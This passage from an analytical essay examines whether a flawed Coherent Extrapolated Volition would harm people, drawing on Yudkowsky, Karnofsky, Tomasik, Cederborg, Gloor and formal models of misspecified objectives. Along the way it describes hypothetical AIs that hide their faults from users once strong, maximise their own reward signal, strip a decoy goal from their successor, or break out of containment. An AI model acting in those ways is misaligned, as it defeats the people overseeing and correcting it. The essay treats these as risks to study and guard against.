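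Yudkowsky's argument requires only a few drives to be essential, even if the others simply add to the total value. If five of the 245 are essential, programmers who forget one drive at random have a 2% chance of losing everything, and programmers who forget ten have a 19% chance. Real programmers would probably do worse, because they are most likely to forget what everyone takes for granted, such as that a good experience should not repeat for a billion years. As Yudkowsky observes, our shared emotional psychology is an "invisible background assumption" when people deal with one another.

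CEV is less likely than a written list of values to omit something like boredom, since an AI that could read brains would find it in all of them. But many people wish they were less easily bored, so a slightly careless extrapolation might still treat boredom as a flaw to remove.

Fragility in this sense is also different from harm. One contribution to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future is barren because it achieves a tiny fraction of the best possible value. Even our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction. A faulty CEV that gave us that world would miss nearly all the possible value under the multiplicative formula, but it would leave humanity much better off. *No Easy Eutopia* is therefore a good reason to expect a faulty CEV to waste opportunities, but a much weaker reason to expect it to harm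 anyone.

The risk of harm depends partly on how far the AI pursues its goals. If the village's AI values fish slightly too much, the river ends up with a few extra trout when the AI's powers are modest, but the AI may turn the houses into fishponds if it has unlimited powers and wants as many fish as possible. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to "satisfice", or settle for a good enough result, by giving civilisation emergency first aid and leaving people to decide their own futures. It might then need only a rough model of humanity, because mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a large population.

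A CEV with such restraint would make many small errors tolerable. But Yudkowsky was guessing what people would want, and a faulty extrapolation may not give the AI that restraint. Mistakes about individuals also cancel out only if they point in different directions, and a biased model makes the same mistake about everyone.

Critics of the fragility argument can also point out that people's values differ. If a slight difference is enough to ruin the future, then Mary should fear a world run according to Fred's extrapolated volition almost as much as a world of paperclips. That seems wrong to most people. Perhaps Fred and Mary are alike in the ways that matter because they have similar bodies, brains and upbringings. Or perhaps other people's values look safe only because nobody has had the power to pursue them to the limit.

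If the second explanation is correct, CEV could fail even without any engineering faults, because the extrapolated people may agree on little. If the first is correct, nearly right values can protect us, provided that they are right about certain things, plausibly including respect for other people's choices. For example, Fred may have bad taste in music and still be a safe ruler if he lets Mary choose what she listens to.

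### A small share of concern

An AI that mainly wants something else might still spare people if it cared about them a little. The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* supports part of this idea with a simple calculation. Let U be a complete and correct measure of human values, and let W be some unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, that can add at most one unit to the AI's score. The AI maximises W + U. Call the world it chooses *x* and the best possible world for humans *y*. Since the AI chose *x*, we know that

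W(x) + U(x) ≥ W(y) + U(y)

W(x) is at most 1 and W(y) is at least 0, so U(x) ≥ U(y) − 1, which means people lose at most one unit compared with the best world. If one unit is small by human standards, the paperclips do almost no damage. The post concludes that values are fragile while someone is still defining them, but reasonably robust once they are fully spelled out.

The guarantee weakens as the AI's concern for people shrinks. If it maximises W + U/1000, the same steps show only that people lose no more than a thousand units, which may be everything they have. A defender of the idea would say that such an AI could still be kind. If leaving Earth alone reduced what it could achieve by a billionth, and it valued our survival at two billionths of that total, it would leave us alone.

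This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the AI's small concern is for actual people and what they want. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has been told to pay attention to social entities and fills the solar system with tiny interacting agents that push billiard balls around. The AI does care about social beings, in a way, but it has found some that need far fewer resources than we do. A faulty CEV might similarly care about the simplified people in its own model. The calculation above also takes U to be a complete and correct account of human values, which a faulty CEV lacks. A partly correct concern could even be worse for us than indifference, because it might give the AI a reason to keep people alive in terrible conditions.

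A commenter on the post objected to the assumption that anything missing from an AI's goal will disappear. The modern economy produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. People may value their autonomy largely because it helps them get other things, so an AI that aimed at those things might preserve some autonomy too. That could happen while autonomy remained useful, but an AI that found a better way to provide those things would have no reason to keep it. Yudkowsky's robots, which protect people at the cost of their liberty, are an example of such an AI.

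Others have suggested that an AI might spare us out of caution. In the comments under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong page from 2012, one participant argued that killing everyone would bring an AI little benefit and might offend more powerful onlookers, such as hidden alien machines or whoever might be simulating our universe. The participant still thought the result could be a huge loss compared with a good outcome. We have no way to estimate how seriously a superintelligence would take such onlookers, or what it would think they wanted, so this argument is a poor reason to launch a doubtful CEV.

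### A roughly right start

The 2004 paper relies on a different hope, that the initial dynamic only has to be good enough to find a better replacement. Yudkowsky compares this to an AI that starts out just clever enough to improve its own code and goes on to make itself superintelligent.

Yudkowsky describes the repair as a series of steps. An AI can first ask what definition of wisdom people would choose if they knew more and thought faster. It can then extrapolate people who are wise by that definition, ask them for a better one, and repeat. It can't begin by asking what definition people would choose if they were wiser, because it doesn't yet know what "wiser" means. He compares the process to climbing a mountain, where the extrapolation has to start in the foothills of a person's current self and the volition at the top can't lift it up.

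An early mistake can therefore lead the AI to the wrong end point. Suppose that the first definition of wisdom gives too much credit to calmness. The people it selects as wise will be very calm, and they may choose a second definition that favours calmness even more. Each step is an improvement by the standard in use at the time, but that standard is itself flawed.

Suppose a first procedure has ten units of error. It can detect eight of them by its own standard, and the other two are errors in that standard. If each revision removes half of the detectable error, the total falls from 10 to 6, then 4, 3, and 2.5, but never below 2. An observer would see rapid progress and shrinking corrections, and might conclude that the process was approaching the truth. If the standard is bad enough, the revisions can even increase the error. An AI that is only half good has no particular reason to become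 better when it revises its own values.

A small risk at each revision can also add up. In the discussion published by MIRI, Yudkowsky called each self-modification a potentially critical failure, because an error in the part that controls rewriting can "twist the future purpose of the system". If an AI rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving its purpose, the purpose has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. If the chance per rewrite is 99.9999%, the overall chance rises to 99.9%. Yudkowsky worried much less about parts of an AI whose work something else could check. If the AI can verify a mathematical proof, for example, it hardly matters what produced it, unless the producer is a hostile superintelligence that can break out and attack the rest of the system.

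Alignment researchers have a related hope for AIs that are corrigible, meaning disposed to let people correct them or switch them off. Users of a nearly corrigible AI would want to know about its remaining faults, so the AI would help to find and remove them, and would become more corrigible as a result. People call this the "basin of corrigibility", because the AI is like a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever in the bowl it starts.

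The basin has a great advantage over CEV's self-repair because its corrections come from living people, who can notice faults that the AI's own standard would miss. But Yudkowsky's design does not include this kind of correction after launch. So if the basin exists, it is a better argument for a limited AI that people can keep correcting than for launching a rough CEV.

An AI with some kinds of faults would not keep helping people correct them. An AI whose goal is to satisfy its users may help them find its faults while it is weak but hide them once it is strong. Yudkowsky describes a similar failure in an AI that people train by pressing a reward button whenever it pleases them. The AI may end up filling the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward. Nobody knows how close to corrigible an AI has to be before it reliably helps people correct its remaining faults. Mathematicians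 have studied simplified cases in which a machine decides whether to let a person switch it off.

Self-repair could also produce different values for no good reason. Marcello, a LessWrong commenter, made an early objection to CEV that people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they hear arguments, or on their mood at the time. Suppose that Fred hears a moving case for liberty on Monday and one for equality on Tuesday. By Tuesday he may be attached to liberty and look for flaws in the case for equality. If he had heard them in the opposite order, he might have become an egalitarian. An AI that simulates only one order will report the values it produces as Fred's real values.

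A thoughtful Fred would learn about this effect and try to allow for it. Most people dislike the idea that their deepest values depend on the order in which they heard arguments, so they might keep reflecting until the order stopped mattering. This could remove some of the problem, but there might still be several stable sets of values Fred could settle on, each of which would look right to him once he held it.

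Where reflection could lead to several such end points, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep acceptable options open and not choose between them itself. He also accepted that chance would play a part, writing that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might have a huge effect on the destiny of humanity, as might a science fiction novel or a line in a cartoon.

Some of this dependence on chance is harmless. If all the end points are worlds people would love, picking one at random still gives an excellent result. Marcello's objection is a problem for anyone who thinks CEV has a single right answer, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are bad. The objection is more worrying when the AI is faulty. An AI that has tried only one order of arguments won't detect the other end points, so it won't keep them open as options, and its answer may still look coherent.

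People would need less luck to reach a good future if they could aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, makes this point with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but powered flight is common because designers aimed for it. Similarly, people could reach a good future even if very few possible futures are good. The analogy is weaker if a CEV has to work the first time, because aircraft designers could learn from many crashes.

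### Karnofsky's objection

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the lack of practice central to his 2012 criticism of Yudkowsky's institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces the relevant part. He supposes that the institute has built an AI far more intelligent than any human and has a formal argument that its utility function is "Friendly". The institute believes the argument is airtight, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching the AI on would lead to a bad outcome, essentially as bad as if nobody had tried to make it friendly.

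Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this number. He quoted Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, who drew a comparison with cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove that a system is secure, only for someone to find a mistake in the proof or in the definition of "secure". Dai expected proofs about friendly AI to be harder. Karnofsky thought that Dai had understated the danger. The programmers might state their values correctly, but the values themselves might be catastrophic. Or the utility function might be fine, but the AI's model of the world might be flawed in a way that became apparent only after the AI had substantially changed its surroundings.

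These cases reflected a general intuition that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He preferred to build AIs that worked as tools and did not act on their own.

Karnofsky's objection applies especially strongly to CEV, because CEV is a complicated plan that people can fully test only by launching it. He gave reasons to expect errors, but he relied mostly on Yudkowsky, whose institute he was criticising, to explain why they would be deadly. He wrote that, by the institute's own arguments, even a small error would probably lead to catastrophe. If values are less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks, a mistake in the proof is still likely, but the 90% figure for disaster is much too high.

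Yudkowsky answered some of this in a discussion with Karnofsky that MIRI published. He said that a team able to show that a complex superintelligence had a 90% chance of working could probably reach 99.99999% with a little more effort, but he did not argue that a small error would be harmless. He also did not think that statistical testing alone could reach even 90%. Ten thousand trials in simulation are a poor guide to the first trial in reality, because conditions differ and becoming superintelligent would change many things that nobody had been able to vary before. He therefore wanted designers to build in safety from the start and to be most rigorous about the parts that control self-modification.

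Luke Muehlhauser, another member of the institute, compared the work to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers combine proofs, tests and spare hardware because failure is so expensive. Yudkowsky thought a safe superintelligence would be harder to build. Steinhardt pointed out that Mars engineers also benefit from a simple environment: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff."

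This only partly answers Karnofsky's point about confidence. Greater rigour can reduce errors, but Karnofsky's hundred experts had already been rigorous, and he still expected them to fail. A commenter on the LessWrong page argued more simply that a careful attempt may well go wrong, but that if nobody makes one, someone else will almost certainly build an unfriendly AI. That is a reason to try even at poor odds, as long as a failed attempt is no worse than the disaster it was meant to prevent. Muehlhauser did not assume this, and he hoped technical research would show, among other things, how many AIs worse than a paperclip maker lie close to a friendly one.

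## Thought experiments in which nearly right is worse than plainly wrong

An AI that only wants paperclips might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would not set out to make anyone suffer. Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, argues on his website Reducing Suffering that an AI with almost human values could do worse. Such an AI takes an interest in minds like ours, so its mistakes are more likely to involve creatures that can suffer. He calls this a near miss, meaning an attempt that just fails. (In accident reports, the same phrase means that nobody was hurt.)

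Near misses matter most for the third standard of harmlessness, which requires only that the outcome be no worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that the fate of a whole civilisation could be worse than that. They note that people already judge some conditions to be worse than death. Most of the seriously ill hospital patients in one survey said this about being unable to get out of bed, though they were imagining the condition and not necessarily living with it. In a deliberately simple scoring system, Sotala and Gloor give a mostly happy life +1, a mostly unhappy one −1 and a life that never begins 0. A future with more unhappy lives than happy ones then scores below an empty universe.

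### A minus sign and a misunderstanding

In Tomasik's first case, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect model of humanity's utility function, V, and people tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then flips a sign in the computer's memory, so the AI maximises −V. It spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with whatever humans hate most, which is by definition the worst outcome within its power.

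A reversed sign does more harm when the AI has a better model of what people value. If the village's AI had learned only that people like fish, the error would make it take away their fish. An AI that had learned everything the villagers cared about could also work out what each of them dreaded, and the same error would make it bring that about.

Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory can fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and separate teams can write the utility function independently and compare their versions. He worries slightly more about human error. In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake Google security warning. A campaign IT staffer told an aide that the email was "legitimate" and that Podesta should change his password. The staffer later said he had meant to type "illegitimate".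 His reply helped hackers get into Podesta's account, whereas a line of gibberish would have done no damage. Engineers have also made a sign error in a real training run.

A complete reversal is at least easy to recognise. Any Last Judge who saw a preview of SignFlip would stop it, if the error was present before launch. A reversal of one part of the function would be harder to spot, because most of the preview would look excellent.

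Tomasik's second case, MisconfiguredMinds, involves a less dramatic fault than SignFlip. People ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It builds slightly abnormal brains, and the creatures live with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. They would suffer much less than in SignFlip, because the AI is not aiming at suffering, but Tomasik still finds the prospect terrifying.

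A faulty CEV could reach this outcome through an ordinary modelling error. Suppose it correctly predicts that people would want many new happy lives. It has a test for happiness that it learned from human brains, and the test works well on them. It then designs brains that need fewer resources and pass the test, but nobody has checked whether the test still detects happiness in brains of this new kind.

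Tomasik shows that good values can make such an error worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows for the price of one person. If a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a human's, a botched universe of cows contains 2.8 times as much suffering, weighted in this way, as a botched universe of people. Campaigners who persuaded humanity to care about cows would have made that universe more likely. (Tomasik offers the neuron count only as a crude illustration.)

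Leaving some values out doesn't give general protection either. An AI that cared only about happiness, not suffering, would be safer in SignFlip, because reversing its goal would produce a lack of happiness instead of torment. In MisconfiguredMinds, an AI that cared only about preventing suffering would be safer, because it would have no reason to create all those minds.

### Effort, risk and one chance in a million

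Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government raises no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% but raises some in between. Without any alignment research, the AI's goals have nothing to do with human values and a near miss is almost impossible. Perfect research also rules one out, so the risk is highest somewhere in the middle.

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let *e* be the quality of the research, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the AI's goal involves human values with probability *e*, and that, if it does, the programmers get those values exactly right with probability *e*. The chance of a near miss is then

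e × (1 − e)

and the chance of complete success is e². Raising *e* from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the chance of success from 1% to 25%, but it also increases the chance of a near miss from 9% to 25%. Raising it again to 0.9 brings the chance of success to 81% and the chance of a near miss back to 9%. The real curve need not be symmetrical, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on. Tomasik therefore thinks that people who worry about near misses should study how to avoid them, instead of trying to increase or reduce alignment research as a whole.

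He also gives a calculation in which even a tiny chance of SignFlip is too much. Call the greatest possible amount of suffering in the reachable universe 1, and suppose that the future would contain a millionth of that by default. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth. If *p* is the chance that its sign flips, the expected suffering with such an AI is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p

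If the AI has no concern for suffering, the expected suffering is 0.000001. Giving it that concern therefore makes things worse whenever *p* is greater than one in a million. This calculation is much less worrying for someone who wants to create happiness, because the universe contains very little happiness compared with what is possible, so they could lose little and gain much.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and the millionth is his guess. The result also depends on how we weigh happiness against suffering. Suppose the alternative to launching is an empty universe worth 0. Classical utilitarians, who count equal amounts of happiness and suffering as equally important, would accept any chance of a flip below one half. If the worst future is 100 times as bad as the best one is good, the chance must be below 1 in 101. Sotala and Gloor describe another widespread intuition, that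 no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Someone who holds it would refuse any additional risk of torture for the sake of happier lives.

Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does good among people who research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI. He does not conclude that such concern is harmful overall.

He also doubts that near misses are worse overall than complete failures. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive. A paperclip maker would simulate those agonies if doing so helped it to plan. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create fewer sentient beings than a perfectly aligned one. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) gives further reasons to fear an AI that nobody controls, which might run simulations of evolution detailed enough to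 contain sentient animals, or build worker programs that can suffer.

Near misses may still be worse on average if cases like SignFlip are bad enough to outweigh their rarity, but Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion. The claim that a faulty CEV would be harmless fails regardless of the average, because some plausible faults lead to outcomes worse than extinction.

### A parliament at the mercy of its cruellest members

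*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, by Thomas Cederborg, examines the version in which simulated delegates, one for each person, negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. His main thought experiment assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, so any disaster must come from the negotiation and voting rules.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested such a parliament in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, and Arbital later adapted it for CEV. Its most unusual rule is that the delegates must negotiate as if the AI would choose one vote at random and carry it out, although the AI doesn't actually do this. The rule protects minorities, because without it a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

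Cederborg adds a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the greatest possible punishment. They would want this punishment after extrapolation and are not bluffing to gain an advantage. Their delegates will vote for it unless someone offers them a better deal, so the heretics' delegates have to treat each of those votes as a real chance that it will happen.

In his note on Arbital, Yudkowsky restates the problem with numbers. Suppose that 1% of people want hell for everyone else, that heaven is worth +1 to each of the others, and that hell is worth −100. An empty future is worth 0. If the talks fail, the other 99% expect

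0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

They would be better off with nothing, so their delegates should agree to let the fanatics use every resource in the universe as they please, in return for a promise not to hurt anyone.

If hell is worse still, the fanatics can demand more than resources. With hell at −1,000, the gamble is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the heretics' delegates should accept any certain punishment that is less bad. In Cederborg's example of a "lesser" punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed to make the heretic care about them as much as possible, and torments each mind for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

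A superintelligence is good at thinking of worse hells, and the worse the hell, the fewer fanatics it takes to make the gamble worse than nothing. With hell at −100, they need to be more than 1 in 101 of the population. With hell a million times as bad as heaven is good, about one person in a million is enough, or roughly eight thousand people worldwide. Cederborg also has to assume that the fanatics prefer a nearly certain lesser punishment to a tiny chance of the greatest one. If they valued punishment in proportion to the pain it caused, any deal that was better for the heretics would be worse for them, and the two sides could not agree.

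The heretics surrender to avoid a lottery that the AI will never hold. If their delegates could act on the fact that there will be no lottery, they could outvote the fanatics. But the design doesn't allow this, so the AI hands the future to the fanatics even though it is working exactly as its builders intended.

A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested that five people dividing up cake and spankings could have the same problem if one of them were a sadist. Suppose that a cake is worth +1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −10. The gamble gives each of them a 4/5 chance of cake and a 1/5 chance of a spanking, which is worth 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2, so they should give up all the cake to avoid it.

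Extrapolation would probably remove many of the fanatics, because people who want to punish heretics often rely on factual beliefs about what a god has commanded, and might lose those beliefs if they knew more. But the parliament is safe only if extrapolation removes nearly all of them, and some people's wish for revenge doesn't depend on any factual mistake.

Cederborg proposes to fix this by restricting which preferences count. The AI ignores a preference about Steve unless that preference expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. Everyone gets the same protection. The fanatics can no longer threaten Steve, because their wish to hurt him doesn't count in the negotiations.

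The rule needs careful definitions. A fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul, and the programmers must decide whether that counts as concern for his well-being. The wish to stop Fred from killing Steve is partly about Fred, who would not approve of it. The rule also protects only the people the AI extrapolates, so a fanatic could still ask the AI to create new heretics and torture them. Everyone who cared about those minds would again have something to fear. Cederborg himself describes this kind of control as necessary but not sufficient.

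Cederborg also argues, much more broadly, that Steve has a decisive reason to oppose every version of CEV. In any AI that does what a group wants, billions of other people outweigh Steve, so he has almost no influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts. The parliament is strong evidence against one bargaining rule but weaker evidence for this general conclusion. A version of CEV that gave strong objections enough weight, and did not start from an imaginary lottery, might protect Steve even though he controlled very little.

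Yudkowsky's concession covers only the random-dictator rule, though he added that anyone who couldn't be relied on to notice the flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. On the same page, he had listed as an advantage of the parliament that a few determined people could stop cruelty to animals by spending their influence on that one issue, but the fanatics use the same power to demand cruelty.

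### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

Cederborg's rule deals with one flaw that somebody noticed. Designers who expect to miss other flaws can try to limit how bad the result of any flaw could be. Yudkowsky discusses this approach in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which he last edited in December 2017. A hyperexistential risk is one whose outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that an AI's design should be very different from any design that could produce such an outcome, so that no small error can turn the intended design into a hyperexistentially dangerous one.

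An AI that contains V violates this principle because changing a single sign would make it maximise −V. A hostile agent that wants something from an AI that maximises V can also use V to choose its threat, since the most effective threat is to bring about the future with the lowest V.

One possible fix is to give the AI a decoy. Its utility function becomes

U = V + W

where W treats some meaningless event as the worst thing that could ever happen. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular long number written on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Extortionists would threaten to print the number instead of threatening to torture people.

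Yudkowsky thinks this would fail. The AI would notice that nobody would ever print the number if its own utility function did not mention it. The easiest way for the AI to prevent the printing is therefore to leave W out of its successor, which removes the protection. He suggests choosing an event that would occasionally happen anyway, so that the AI has a reason to keep W. The designers would then have to set W's weight carefully, or the AI might neglect V to prevent a trivial event. The decoy also works only if the error reverses the whole of U. If it reverses V alone, the AI maximises −V + W, so it torments people and avoids printing the number.

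Others have developed the decoy as a defence against threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and notes that Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* recommends giving an AI a "meaningless" goal as a honeypot for extortionists. The AI would have to take threats against the honeypot about as seriously as threats against people, or extortionists would go back to threatening people.

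Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to keep the dangerous information out of the AI. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid affecting the world except in ways its operators had approved. People who labelled examples for it would give death and every fate worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the AI's goal might still kill everyone, but nothing in that goal would single out fates worse than death as a target.

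He accepts that such an AI would remain close to designs that cause extinction. Anything powerful enough to save the world could destroy it after a simple failure, and many goals would lead it to do so. Engineers can only try to prevent those failures, as they do with a calculator that would answer −34 instead of 34 if one sign were wrong. Very few goals lead to hell, so he thinks it is reasonable to stay far from all of them.

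This protection rules out CEV for an early AI. Yudkowsky says that such an AI should not try to learn human values in general, because anything that contains enough information to identify V also contains enough to identify its minimum. CEV needs that information to work. Separation therefore supports his advice to build a limited AI first, but it can't make a faulty CEV safe.

Two readers' comments on the Arbital page raise problems even for the limited AI. One reader pointed out that if the AI gives death and torture the same label, it has no preference between them, so it might prevent death and allow torture when it can prevent only one. It would also refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The other reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since valuing a cheeseburger means preferring it to going without. An AI with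 a narrow task may need to make only a few such comparisons, which is another reason to keep the task narrow.

### Giving the AI something else to do

Gloor observes that a good future requires many things to go right together, while avoiding the worst futures may require much less. He therefore recommends "fail-safe" measures, meaning anything that reduces the suffering an AI causes if its designers lose control of it. He credits Tomasik with the central idea and Oesterheld with others.

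One of these measures is a backup goal. The designers give the AI an ambitious main goal, such as CEV, and a set of safety criteria. If the implementation of the main goal fails the criteria, the AI switches to a simpler, more modest goal. If CEV failed, for instance, the AI might repair the village's river banks after floods and otherwise leave the river alone.

Gloor points out that people with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and that the switch must happen in the right circumstances. Suppose a hundred teams each build a CEV, half of them sound and half faulty, and their criteria catch 80% of the faulty systems but also reject 10% of the sound ones. Forty faulty systems switch to the backup and ten do not, so the number of disasters falls from fifty to ten. But five good futures are lost because sound systems switch to the backup unnecessarily.

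The 80% is the doubtful part, because criteria that rely on the extrapolation would share its mistakes, as extrapolated judges do. A backup triggered by a malfunction would also never start in the parliamentary CEV, where nothing malfunctions. The designers would need a criterion that applies to the outcome itself, such as a ban on creating minds that suffer, and they would have to express it correctly without relying on CEV.

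Even a modest backup goal can be dangerous. Gloor compares an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that only wants to protect a single paperclip. The first needs nearly all its resources for paperclips. The second has resources to spare and might run enormous simulations, perhaps containing minds that suffer, to look for remote threats to its paperclip. He concludes that easily satisfied goals may lead to more suffering, although AIs with such goals might also be easier to bargain with. A backup therefore needs to limit what the AI does to achieve its goal, as well as the goal itself.

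For researchers who don't expect their AI to become powerful, Gloor suggests "dummy goals". These would be easy to program, challenging enough to measure the AI's progress, and tolerable in their results if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent. The difficulty is persuading people to take precautions against something they don't expect. With a similar aim, Stastny (2025) asked in *Plan B* whether researchers could change language models that might remain misaligned so that their failures would be less severe.

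### When chalk helps a climber fall further

Precautions can also let a dangerous project continue for longer. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her get higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones.

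They apply the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a serious failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least ten thousand deaths, is certain to happen eventually. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure, and the AI becomes more powerful in the meantime. So if we shouldn't do things we expect to make matters worse, we shouldn't introduce the safety measures.

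The argument is valid but depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose that abandoning safety work leads to an early failure that does 10 units of harm, while continuing leads either to lasting success or to a later failure that does 1,000. If the later failure is certain, continuing is a hundred times worse. If success only avoids the harm, continuing is better only when the chance of failure is below 1%. But if success also brings 1,000 units of benefit, continuing is better as long as that chance is below about 50%.

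Cappelen and colleagues think lasting success is very unlikely. Safety depends on people who make mistakes, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Even if safety measures are usually good enough, a single lapse can end that success, and a later lapse does more harm. These are good reasons to expect failures if AIs keep growing more powerful, but they do not show that failure is certain. A team could also stop before its AI became powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

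Another objection is that the argument considers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but we should obviously still save it. They accept this but reply that AI may not be like the terrorist. A small early disaster might frighten people into preventing a larger one, and an AI that seems safe might attract more money and reach the point of catastrophe sooner. Both effects are possible, but neither follows from the story of the climber, and their size depends on how governments and companies behave.

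Cappelen and colleagues warn that trying to reduce the damage of a failure, which seems better than postponing it, can also backfire. If the attempt makes the time of failure less predictable, later failures may add more harm than earlier ones avoid. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the expected damage is (25 + 225) ÷ 2 = 125 units.

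Cappelen and colleagues also admit in a footnote that once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, going higher can't make the fall any worse. A superintelligence that runs a badly flawed CEV may already be at that height. If extinction were the worst possible outcome, improving the design further would risk little. The argument applies beyond that point only because AI could do worse than kill everyone, and they mention eternal torture as an example. Improving a CEV from hopeless to nearly right could then be like giving the climber chalk, because a hopeless version might stop working or kill us, while a nearly right one might know enough about us to do something worse.

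Cappelen and colleagues make an exception for handles fixed to the rock. These help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall, so they may be worth providing even if she is sure to slip. A working backup goal would be like one of these handles. But it would also make a nervous team more willing to launch a CEV, so it would have to work more often than the team's caution would have prevented the launch.

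## Mathematical models of optimising a slightly wrong objective

A nearly correct CEV might still do great harm if an AI optimises it strongly enough. Researchers have studied this problem in simplified mathematical models, where they can state every assumption and work out what follows. Several of these models include an AI that optimises a slightly wrong account of what people want, though none includes a CEV.

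### A good that the AI leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person and a robot. The person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The person sets the objective once, and the robot then increases it as far as these limits allow.

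If the robot ever settles on a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If a missing feature were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by shifting some of that feature's resources to a feature in its objective, so the state would not be final.

How bad this is depends on what life is like at the minimum. Suppose two goods, *a* and *b*, share 10 units of a resource. People start with one unit of each, which leaves eight unused, and the AI maximises only *a*. It uses up the spare units and then starts taking units from *b*. The table gives the value to people at each stage under two formulas, one with square roots and one with natural logarithms.

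| Stage | a | b | Value if √a + √b | Value if ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Spare units used up | 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| A tenth of a unit of b left | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| A hundredth left | 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |

With square roots, people end up better off than they began. The error loses nearly a third of the best possible value, but it is harmless by the first standard, which compares the outcome with a world where nobody built the AI. With logarithms, the same behaviour makes people worse off without limit, because logarithms treat the second good as essential. If *a* is food and *b* is music, people with no music can still enjoy their food, but if *b* is water, no amount of food can make up for a lack of it.

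A faulty AI is also more likely to improve a poor world than a comfortable one. If people begin with more than 2.5 units of each good, the AI leaves them worse off even with square roots, because the total value they start with is already above the 3.16 they end up with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find the general conditions under which every incomplete objective eventually leads to ruin. For any level of value, the possible worlds that are at least that good must form a compact set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The minimum of a missing feature must also be low enough for its loss to reduce value. If the compactness condition fails, the robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

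Diminishing returns are a common reason for the condition to hold. The tenth loaf of bread is worth less to someone than the first, but a robot that maximises the number of loaves keeps baking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a recommendation system for a website with four goals, which were advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The system optimised only two of these goals, and whichever two they chose, it eventually left the website worse off than at the start.

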